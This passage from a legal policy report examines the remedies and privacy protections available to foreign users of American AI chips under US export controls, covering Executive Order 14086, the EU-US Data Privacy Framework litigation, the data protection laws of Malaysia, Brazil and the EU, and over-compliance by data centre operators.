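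The student might instead sue the United States for damages under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which covers some wrongs by federal employees but excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. In 2004 the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to a Mexican doctor whom US agents had arranged to have kidnapped in Mexico. Although the agents had planned the kidnapping in California, the Court held that his claim arose in Mexico because he was injured there. The European Court of Human Rights took nearly the opposite approach in Wieder, where it looked at where the officials had acted. If the student loses her chips in Kuala Lumpur because of a false entry made in Washington, the 2004 decision probably blocks her claim.

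### How the interception procedure works

Executive Order 14086 provides a much fuller procedure, but it covers only signals intelligence, so it would not correct the false entry at BIS. The student could use it, for example, if she were doing her doctorate in Berlin, rented chips from an American cloud company, and suspected that the NSA had read her messages.

She writes to a German data protection authority. Under the White House order, she must explain why she suspects a violation, how her data reached the United States and what she wants done. She does not have to prove that anyone intercepted her messages. The German authority checks her identity, confirms that the complaint meets the conditions and sends it to Washington.

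The intelligence director's Civil Liberties Protection Officer investigates, with access to classified files, and decides whether an agency broke American law in a way that harmed the student's privacy. That law includes the Constitution, surveillance statutes and the order's own requirements of necessity and proportionality. The officer must be impartial but also has to give "appropriate deference" to national security officials. If there was a violation, the officer can require the agency to delete messages, stop collecting them, limit who sees them or withdraw an intelligence report, and the agency must obey. The order does not list money among the remedies.

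Either the student or the agency can then ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the officer's decision. The Attorney General set up this court by regulation inside the executive branch and appoints its judges, who must come from outside the government. Three judges hear each case and select a special advocate with a security clearance to argue for the student's interests. But the student cannot see the evidence, and secrecy rules restrict what the advocate may discuss with her. The judges can replace the officer's decision with their own, which binds the intelligence agencies.

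The student gets the same reply whether the NSA has never heard of her or has just deleted a thousand of her emails. It neither confirms nor denies that anyone monitored her, and says that the review either found no violation or led to an order for "appropriate remediation". There is a good reason for this secrecy, since a more informative answer would let a spy find out whether the agency was watching him. But it also means that she cannot tell whether complaining made any difference. The Commerce Department has to check at least every five years whether any of the material has become public, and tell her if it has.

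Complaints can come only from places the Justice Department lists. The Attorney General designated the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area from July 2023, the United Kingdom from October 2023, and Switzerland in 2024. To qualify, a country must protect Americans' data from its own intelligence agencies and allow commercial data transfers to the United States, and its designation must serve US interests. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil do not qualify.

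Eligibility depends on where the data came from, not on the complainant's nationality. A student in Kuala Lumpur might therefore qualify if her cloud company kept her account in Frankfurt before transferring it to the United States, and if a European authority agreed to forward her complaint. She cannot use the procedure if her data went straight from Malaysia. The start-up cannot use it either, because only individuals can complain, and only on their own behalf.

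Very few people have used the procedure, which began operating in July 2023. In a statement on 13 November 2025, PCLOB reported that the Civil Liberties Protection Officer had received one qualifying complaint, which was still pending. The board therefore could not review how the system handled complaints or certify that it was working properly. The low number could mean that the agencies rarely break the rules, but it could equally mean that people don't know about the procedure or see little point in a reply that tells them nothing.

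### Why Europe's courts disagreed about the remedy

Europeans have this procedure because the EU's top court, the Court of Justice, rejected the one before it. EU law lets companies freely send personal data to a foreign country only if that country protects it about as well as the EU does. In 2015, the court struck down an arrangement for transfers to the United States in a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. Its successor, Privacy Shield, let Europeans complain about surveillance to an ombudsperson in the US State Department. The court struck down Privacy Shield in 2020, in the case known as Schrems II. According to *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025), the court rejected the ombudsperson because the office lacked independence and could not issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies. The court also found that US law still permitted disproportionate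 surveillance.

The Data Protection Review Court was meant to fix both defects. The European Commission accepted it in 2023 as part of the new EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, then asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul the Commission's decision.

Latombe lost on 3 September 2025. The General Court relied on the rules about who could become a judge, the limits on executive interference, and the binding effect of the judges' decisions. Latombe had also objected that the Attorney General consulted PCLOB before appointing the judges. The court replied that PCLOB had to be bipartisan and that its members could not hold other government posts. It also held that review after data collection was sufficient, so the United States did not need a judge's approval before each bulk interception.

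By then PCLOB had been down to one member for seven months. This did not affect the outcome because the General Court assessed American law as it stood when the Commission approved the framework in July 2023. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, criticises this choice and considers the ruling less demanding than Schrems II. Nash attributes the choice of date to the kind of case Latombe brought, since a court asked to annul a decision normally judges it on the facts when it was made. Nash's explanation is more convincing, but the ruling still leaves Europeans with an assessment of a system that had changed before the court ruled.

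Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) sets out four grounds:

- the rules on appointing and dismissing the judges do not make them independent;
- a court created by the executive is not one "previously established by law";
- bulk collection needs approval in advance from an independent authority;
- the President should not be able to change the permitted purposes of bulk collection in secret.

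The objection about how the court was created is the hardest to answer. A president could abolish it by revoking one order, but could not do that to a court created by Congress. The General Court replied that the content of the safeguards mattered more than the form of the document containing them. That is sensible while the document stays in force, but a remedy the President can end at will is a weak check on his own agencies.

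The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Schrems had said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new case. If he starts it in a national court, as he did before, European judges will be freer to consider events since 2023.

A victory for Latombe would not directly help anyone in Malaysia. It might hurt Europeans at first, because the Attorney General can withdraw a designation if a country stops allowing commercial transfers or if the designation no longer serves US interests. But a defeat in the Court of Justice has twice led the United States to offer foreigners more. None of the five countries has used access to its own citizens' data as a bargaining tool the way the EU has.

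### Who watches the procedure

The Attorney General consults PCLOB when choosing judges, and the order encourages PCLOB to check every year that the procedure works. Both roles are of limited value if the President can dismiss members at will.

Two of the three Democrats whom President Trump removed in January 2025, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May that their removal was illegal, as reported in Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The government appealed, and on 1 July, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three D.C. Circuit judges suspended his ruling. The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar dispute about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings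 Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

The Supreme Court decided that dispute, Trump v. Slaughter, on 29 June 2026. It held, by six votes to three, that Congress could not require the President to have a good reason for removing the commission's members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that this overruled a 1935 precedent. PCLOB's former members can still argue that their board is different because it investigates and advises but does not enforce the law. The government can answer that PCLOB's statute, unlike the commission's, never expressly limited the President's power to remove members. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) argued for the board's independence while the case was still open.

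Slaughter also caused alarm in Europe. Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) points out that the Commission's 2023 decision had described the Federal Trade Commission as independent and its members as protected from removal without cause. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) concludes that the ruling endangers the whole regime. In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, asked the Commission for a review. An EU official, Louisa Klingvall, told a conference in November that the ruling mainly concerned companies' use of data rather than government access to it, Duball reports.

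The ruling makes it harder to trust any American body whose independence rests on limits on removing its members, even though she is right that the Federal Trade Commission does not hear complaints about spying. The judges of the Data Protection Review Court have less protection than the commissioners had, because Executive Order 14086 stops the Attorney General from removing them without cause but does not mention removal by the President.

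### Complaints to international bodies

A person who finds no remedy in national courts can sometimes complain to the UN Human Rights Committee that a state has violated the ICCPR. The complaint against France over soldiers' pensions reached the Committee this way. But the Committee can hear such complaints only against states that have joined a separate treaty, the ICCPR's first Optional Protocol, and the United States has not. When the United States ratified the ICCPR, it also declared that the main articles would not by themselves give people claims in American courts. So even if the whole Committee agreed that the treaty protects the student in Malaysia, she would have nowhere to file her case against the United States.

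The United States has agreed to let other states complain about it to the Human Rights Committee if they have accepted the same procedure. Malaysia and Singapore cannot use this procedure because they have not joined the ICCPR, and governments have shown no interest in bringing such cases against each other.

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights is a more realistic option. It accepts petitions from individuals against the United States under the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, a 1948 text that protects private life and correspondence. In 1999 it found that the United States had violated the rights of people whom US forces had detained in Grenada, so the commission does not limit the declaration to US territory. The student would still have to show that the United States had authority over her and that she had tried any American remedies that might work. At best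 she would get a public finding and recommendations, which the United States does not regard as binding.

The table below applies these routes to the three users. For the companies, the data entries concern their founders or staff, since privacy remedies mostly belong to individuals.

| Injury and route | Student in Malaysia | Start-up in Singapore | Crop forecaster in Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused compute: appeal to the head of BIS | Not if the reseller refused her on its own | Only if BIS refused the operator a licence | Arguable if BIS refused the operator a licence, within 45 days |
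| Blacklisted: request for removal | Open if BIS lists her; needs a unanimous vote | Same | Same |
| Blacklisted: US court, on the statute | Only if BIS broke a clear command | Same; a factual mistake is not enough | Same |
| Blacklisted: US court, on the Constitution | Almost certainly none | Possible with property or an office in the United States | Same |
| Data misused by BIS: Privacy Act or Judicial Redress Act | None | None for its Singaporean founders | None for its Brazilian staff |
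| Data misused by BIS: Freedom of Information request | May ask, but BIS can probably withhold the file | Same | Same |
| Messages intercepted: Executive Order 14086 | Only for data sent to the United States from a qualifying European country | Founders on the same terms; the company cannot complain | Staff on the same terms; the company cannot complain |
| Any of these: complaint under the ICCPR | None against the United States | None | None |
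| Any of these: Inter-American Commission | Possible, but the result is not binding | Founders only | Owners or staff only |

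## What do host countries and data centre operators owe the users?

The student in Malaysia can hardly hold the United States to account, but she can reach her own government and the reseller that copied her passport much more easily. How much this helps her depends mainly on Malaysian law, because Malaysia has not joined the ICCPR. It also depends on how far Malaysia and its data centres can resist US pressure.

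### Host countries and the ICCPR

The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR, 1966) had 175 parties in March 2026, according to the National University of Singapore's entry on the treaty. Brazil joined in 1992, Thailand in 1996 and Indonesia in 2006, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The Dutch list does not include Malaysia, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, although all three host large numbers of American chips.

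The student therefore has no treaty right to privacy that either Malaysia or the United States accepts, and she cannot take either country to the Human Rights Committee. The founders of the translation start-up in Singapore are in the same position.

She has some protection at home. Malaysia's Federal Court said in 2010 that the constitution's guarantee of personal liberty includes privacy. But Malaysian courts apply the constitution against the state, not against a private company like the reseller. Malaysia and Singapore also adopted the non-binding ASEAN Human Rights Declaration of 2012, which expressly extends privacy to personal data.

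The crop forecaster's staff in Brazil are much better off. Brazil joined the ICCPR's complaints procedure in 2009 and accepts the rulings of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. If the data centre near Campinas leaked an employee's identity documents and the Brazilian authorities ignored it, she could take a complaint against Brazil to an international body after trying the Brazilian courts. Her complaint would be that Brazil had failed to protect her, so it would not depend on whether the United States accepted any duty of its own.

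### Protecting people from a foreign government

The ICCPR's duty to ensure rights requires Brazil to take reasonable steps to prevent companies from harming people on its territory, and to investigate and put right any harm they do (Human Rights Committee, General Comment 31). Brazil would breach this duty if it had no law against data centres mishandling files, or had one and never enforced it, but not every mishandled file would put Brazil in breach.

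The duty also applies when the harm comes from another government. In 2001 Swedish police handed Mohammed Alzery, an Egyptian asylum seeker, to American agents at a Stockholm airport and stood by while the agents mistreated him before flying him to Egypt. In Alzery v. Sweden (2006), the Committee held Sweden responsible because foreign officials had exercised authority on its territory with its consent or acquiescence. The European Court of Human Rights ruled similarly against Macedonia in 2012.

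Reading a customer list is far less serious than mistreating a prisoner, but the Committee's reasoning about consent could apply to both. If Brazil let BIS officials search customer files in Campinas without legal limits, it might share responsibility for the intrusion. The reasoning fits less well when the operator emails the list to Washington, because no foreign official has acted in Brazil. Brazil's ordinary duty to regulate companies covers that case.

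The host does not have to block every transfer. Brazil could decide that catching smugglers justifies sharing some names, provided that a published law allows it and the sharing is proportionate.

Malaysia has no duty under the ICCPR to protect users, but it has the power to do so. International law forbids a state from enforcing its laws on another state's territory without consent, so American inspectors need Malaysia's permission to inspect a data centre in Johor. Malaysia could let them count chips and compare serial numbers but require them to ask a Malaysian authority for customer files.

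### Three data protection laws

Data protection laws turn the general idea of privacy into duties for companies. They protect information about people and generally leave out information about companies. The names of the start-up's founders are therefore personal data, but the identity of its Shenzhen parent is not, so an operator may report it unless a contract or another law keeps it confidential.

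Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act of 2010 covers commercial transactions, including the student's rental. The reseller needs her consent to process her data unless it has another ground, such as performing the contract or meeting a legal obligation. It must tell her in writing why it wants the data and what kinds of third party may receive it, and it must destroy the data once it no longer needs it. Since April 2025 the reseller may send her data to any country whose law protects personal data about as well as Malaysia's does. It may also send the data elsewhere with her consent.

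The act does not define consent, so a sentence about export authorities in the reseller's terms might count as consent. It does not say whether a foreign rule can create a legal obligation. It also does not bind the Malaysian government, so it would not restrict a ministry that received her details from the reseller and passed them to BIS.

Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018 is closer to the European model. An operator can collect owners' names on the basis of its legitimate interests if it takes only what it needs. The law allows transfers abroad to meet a legal or regulatory obligation, but like Malaysia's act, it doesn't specify whether that obligation can come from a foreign government. Brazil would find it awkward to object in principle to direct demands from foreign governments, because its Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that Brazilian authorities could demand user data directly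 from foreign technology companies.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the strictest of the three. It protects anyone whose data is handled by an operator established in the EU, so it would cover the student if she rented her eight chips from a company in Frankfurt. Under Article 48, a foreign court judgment or official decision ordering a company to hand over personal data has legal force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which governments help each other with investigations.

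Under Article 48, a company can sometimes answer a foreign authority's request for data. The European Data Protection Board explains in *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) that the company first needs a legal basis for using the data, and then a separate ground for sending it abroad.

An operator answering BIS would have trouble with the first step. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or national law, which can include an agreement with the United States. The Board rules out relying on the customer's contract to answer a foreign authority, and it considers consent usually inappropriate where an authority is exercising its powers. That leaves the company's legitimate interests, which the Board accepts only in exceptional circumstances. In an earlier opinion on American law enforcement requests, the Board concluded that a person's rights outweighed a company's interest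 in avoiding penalties.

The second step is also difficult. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework covers transfers to American companies that have signed up to it, so it does not cover transfers to BIS, which is a government agency. The GDPR has exceptions, such as one for important reasons of public interest, but the Board reads them narrowly and mainly applies them to occasional transfers. One urgent inquiry about a smuggler might qualify, but a monthly list of customers almost certainly would not.

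The Board also says that a company cannot rely on legitimate interests to store records just in case the police want them, if this has nothing to do with its own business. An operator has a business reason to ask who its customers are, since it could lose its supply of chips, but it has a much weaker reason to keep the student's passport for five years after clearing her.

| | Malaysia | Brazil | EU |
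|---|---|---|---|
| May an operator ask for the names of a customer's owners? | Yes, with notice and usually consent | Yes, if it needs them | Yes, if it needs them |
| Does a US legal demand alone justify sending the names to BIS? | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Can consent justify sending them? | Probably | Yes, if it is specific and the person knows the data will go abroad | Rarely |
| Largest fine | RM1 million | 2 per cent of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per breach | €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
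| Does the law give the person a right to compensation? | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |

### An operator caught between two laws

Suppose BIS asks the Frankfurt operator for a list of everyone who rented chips in October. The operator can refer BIS to the German authorities, as the Board recommends where a treaty provides for cooperation between governments. Referral works best for a criminal investigation. It is slow, and it may not be available for routine questions about a licence.

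The operator could also send BIS less data. BIS mainly needs to know where customers' parent companies are headquartered and how much compute the customers rent, so a table of company names and TPP might be enough, without identifying any individual. If BIS needed to know more about the student, the operator could ask her to write to BIS herself. She could then decide what to send, and the operator would not be transferring her data.

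If the operator attaches a customer list to a licence application, Article 48 may not apply, because BIS has not requested anything, but the list must still pass the two-step test. The Board treats requests through a parent company in a similar way. If BIS asks an American parent for records and the parent asks its German subsidiary for them, Article 48 does not apply, but the subsidiary still needs a legal basis and a ground for the transfer. That ground may be easier to find if the parent belongs to the Data Privacy Framework. A user in Germany may therefore be slightly more exposed with an American-owned provider than with a German one.

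Sometimes none of these options will satisfy BIS, and the operator risks a European fine if it sends the data or risks losing its supply of chips if it doesn't. It can avoid both risks by dropping the customer, which is usually lawful and does the operator little harm, but does harm the user.

### American pressure on Malaysia

BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, more licence requirements and a downgrade of their status in the US export control system. It may also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The summary of the rule does not specify how much evasion a government can miss before BIS decides that the government is tolerating it.

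Such pressure may be lawful. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The United States can also argue that a country profiting from American chips should help stop their misuse. Import restrictions might still break trade agreements, but a country that wants more chips may be reluctant to bring a case.

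Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, Mustaffa reports, so the country has a great deal to lose. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries, with about RM60 billion, but China and Singapore each contributed around RM38 billion. The government therefore has reasons to reassure Washington without driving Chinese customers away.

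Malaysia put controls on the movement of American AI chips in 2025, after pressure from Washington. On 12 November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the country was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Applicants would have to disclose who would run a data centre, where it would be and how many chips it would bring in. This information covers hardware and operators, and would not identify the student.

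At the same event, Johari said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, because he could not see what law it would have broken by buying chips for its own use in data centres. Six days later Malaysia was investigating the company, but Johari still wanted evidence of illegal re-exports. "We cannot simply accuse," AsiaOne quoted him as saying. Megaspeed has denied evading US controls.

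News came on 24 November that the United States had put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, including Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex. Malaysia announced the same day that its investment authority would advise all data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*.

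The advice goes further than the list, which does not clearly prohibit renting out floor space. Malaysia can defend the extra caution, since an operator that housed a blacklisted company's servers could easily end up handling restricted equipment. But a small business that rents compute from one of the seven could lose access even if neither country has accused it of wrongdoing. The advisory would be fairer if it gave these customers time to move their data.

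Even a list of seven names caused some confusion. The United States listed three of the companies under Malaysia, but the Malaysian ministry said that one of them, PT Megaspeed International, was not a Malaysian company and did not operate or rent space in a data centre there. Tan describes it as an Indonesian subsidiary. If two governments can disagree about where a well-known suspect is based, a reseller checking hundreds of unknown customers will make mistakes.

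Malaysia could use its planned law to protect users as well as to satisfy Washington. A Malaysian authority could check customers' ownership and tell BIS only whether an operator was following the rules, sending names when it found evidence of smuggling. The student's passport details would then stay in Malaysia. This would require BIS to trust the authority's work and the student to trust a government exempt from its own data protection act, so the new law would need to limit what officials could keep and share.

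### What the UN asks of companies

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They are not legally binding, but they apply to every company, whether or not the local government protects human rights. The rights they cover include those in the ICCPR, so under the principles the student's reseller should respect the right to privacy in that treaty even though Malaysia has not joined it.

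The Guiding Principles ask companies to carry out "due diligence", which means finding out whether their own business might harm people, acting on the answer, checking whether the action worked and telling those affected. BIS uses the same phrase to mean finding out whether a customer might threaten American security. A reseller could do the BIS check thoroughly without considering whether its own business might harm people.

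The effort should match the company's size and the seriousness of the harm, so a ten-person reseller would not have to commission a long study. It could start by asking whether it needs to see a customer's passport. If it does, it could check the passport on a video call and record the check without keeping a copy. It should also give customers a way to complain and help remedy any harm it has caused. For the student, this could mean having a person review the software's decision and restoring her access if it was based on mistaken identity.

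Chipmakers are further from the user, but the principles still apply to them. A company should use its influence over business partners whose conduct harms people in connection with its products. Nvidia has considerable influence over the distributors and server builders that depend on its chips. It could give them a standard questionnaire that covers only what the rule requires, and set a date for deleting the answers. Resellers might welcome this, because a form Nvidia had approved would be easier to defend to BIS than one they had written themselves.

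The principles can also support refusing a customer. An operator should not rent chips to a police force if it learns that the force wants to use them to track an ethnic minority, even below the BIS threshold. Some questions about what the compute is for therefore protect human rights. Where the law conflicts with human rights, companies should obey the law but honour the rights as far as they can. For example, a data centre that must report a customer might tell her so if the law allows it.

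### Refusing lawful customers

Over-compliance means going further than the law requires to be safe. A 2022 report on over-compliance by Alena Douhan, then the UN's special rapporteur on unilateral sanctions, told the Human Rights Council that banks and other companies refused lawful business because they feared penalties, were unsure what the rules meant, or wanted to avoid the cost of checking. Western governments have opposed her mandate from the start, and many reject her view that most unilateral sanctions are illegal. But her account of companies' incentives does not depend on that view, and the same incentives exist for chips.

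A rough calculation shows how strong they are. Suppose the student pays $2.50 an hour for each of her eight chips, for a month of 720 hours, and the reseller keeps a fifth of the price as profit:

Price = 8 × 720 × $2.50 = $14,400

Profit = 0.2 × $14,400 = $2,880

The Export Control Reform Act allows civil penalties of $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. If the reseller expected to pay $300,000 whenever a customer turned out to be a front, it would lose money on average by accepting anyone with more than about a one per cent chance of being one ($2,880 ÷ $300,000). In practice, it would probably escape a penalty in many such cases, especially if it had asked sensible questions. But it could also lose its supply of chips, and an hour of a lawyer's time could use up much of the profit on the student's order. The reseller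 can therefore rationally refuse her even though she is almost certainly harmless.

The November rule is only weeks old, so the best evidence comes from sanctions. In December 2018 Slack, an American workplace messaging service, closed the accounts of people whose internet addresses it had linked to Iran and other embargoed places. Some had only visited those places, and one was a doctoral student in Vancouver. Slack apologised and restored the accounts it had closed by mistake. These users received publicity, which a student refused by a small reseller in Kuala Lumpur might not get.

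Ownership caused a similar problem in July 2025, when Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy from its email and other services. The EU had just imposed sanctions on Nayara, in which the Russian state oil company Rosneft holds about 49 per cent. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the cut-off, and Microsoft soon restored the services. Microsoft had some reason for caution, because EU sanctions bind its European subsidiaries. But the case shows that a cloud company may cut off the translation start-up over a foreign shareholding before examining whether the law requires it.

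European law offers one way to discourage such refusals. An EU regulation forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, mainly those on Iran and Cuba. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its telephone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, without giving a reason. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that if the evidence suggested Telekom was complying with those sanctions, Telekom would have to prove that it had another reason. But it also required the national court to consider whether forcing Telekom to keep the customer would cost the company too much, since its group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

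The regulation does not cover chip controls, and extending it to them would put operators in an even more difficult position. A host country could adopt only the part about giving reasons. It could require a reseller to tell a rejected customer which rule or name match caused the refusal, and still let the reseller refuse if the concern turned out to be real.

Operators have a good case for sympathy. Those that relied on BIS's earlier opinions must now get licences quickly, under a rule that leaves some important terms unclear. Some may also have reserved electricity for Chinese customers. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that operators have signed for in South-East Asia might never materialise. According to a property consultant in Johor, projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers, or cannot show how they will comply,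 may struggle to get funding. An operator may therefore turn away a Chinese-owned start-up to please its bank, even if BIS would not have objected.

BIS has its own reasons to prevent this. When it announced the rule, it said the United States wanted to promote "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". Harmless customers turned away by nervous resellers may go to Huawei instead. BIS could spell out which checks are enough, then promise not to penalise operators for serving customers who had passed them. Operators would then have less reason to refuse the student or to keep her passport as proof that they had been careful.
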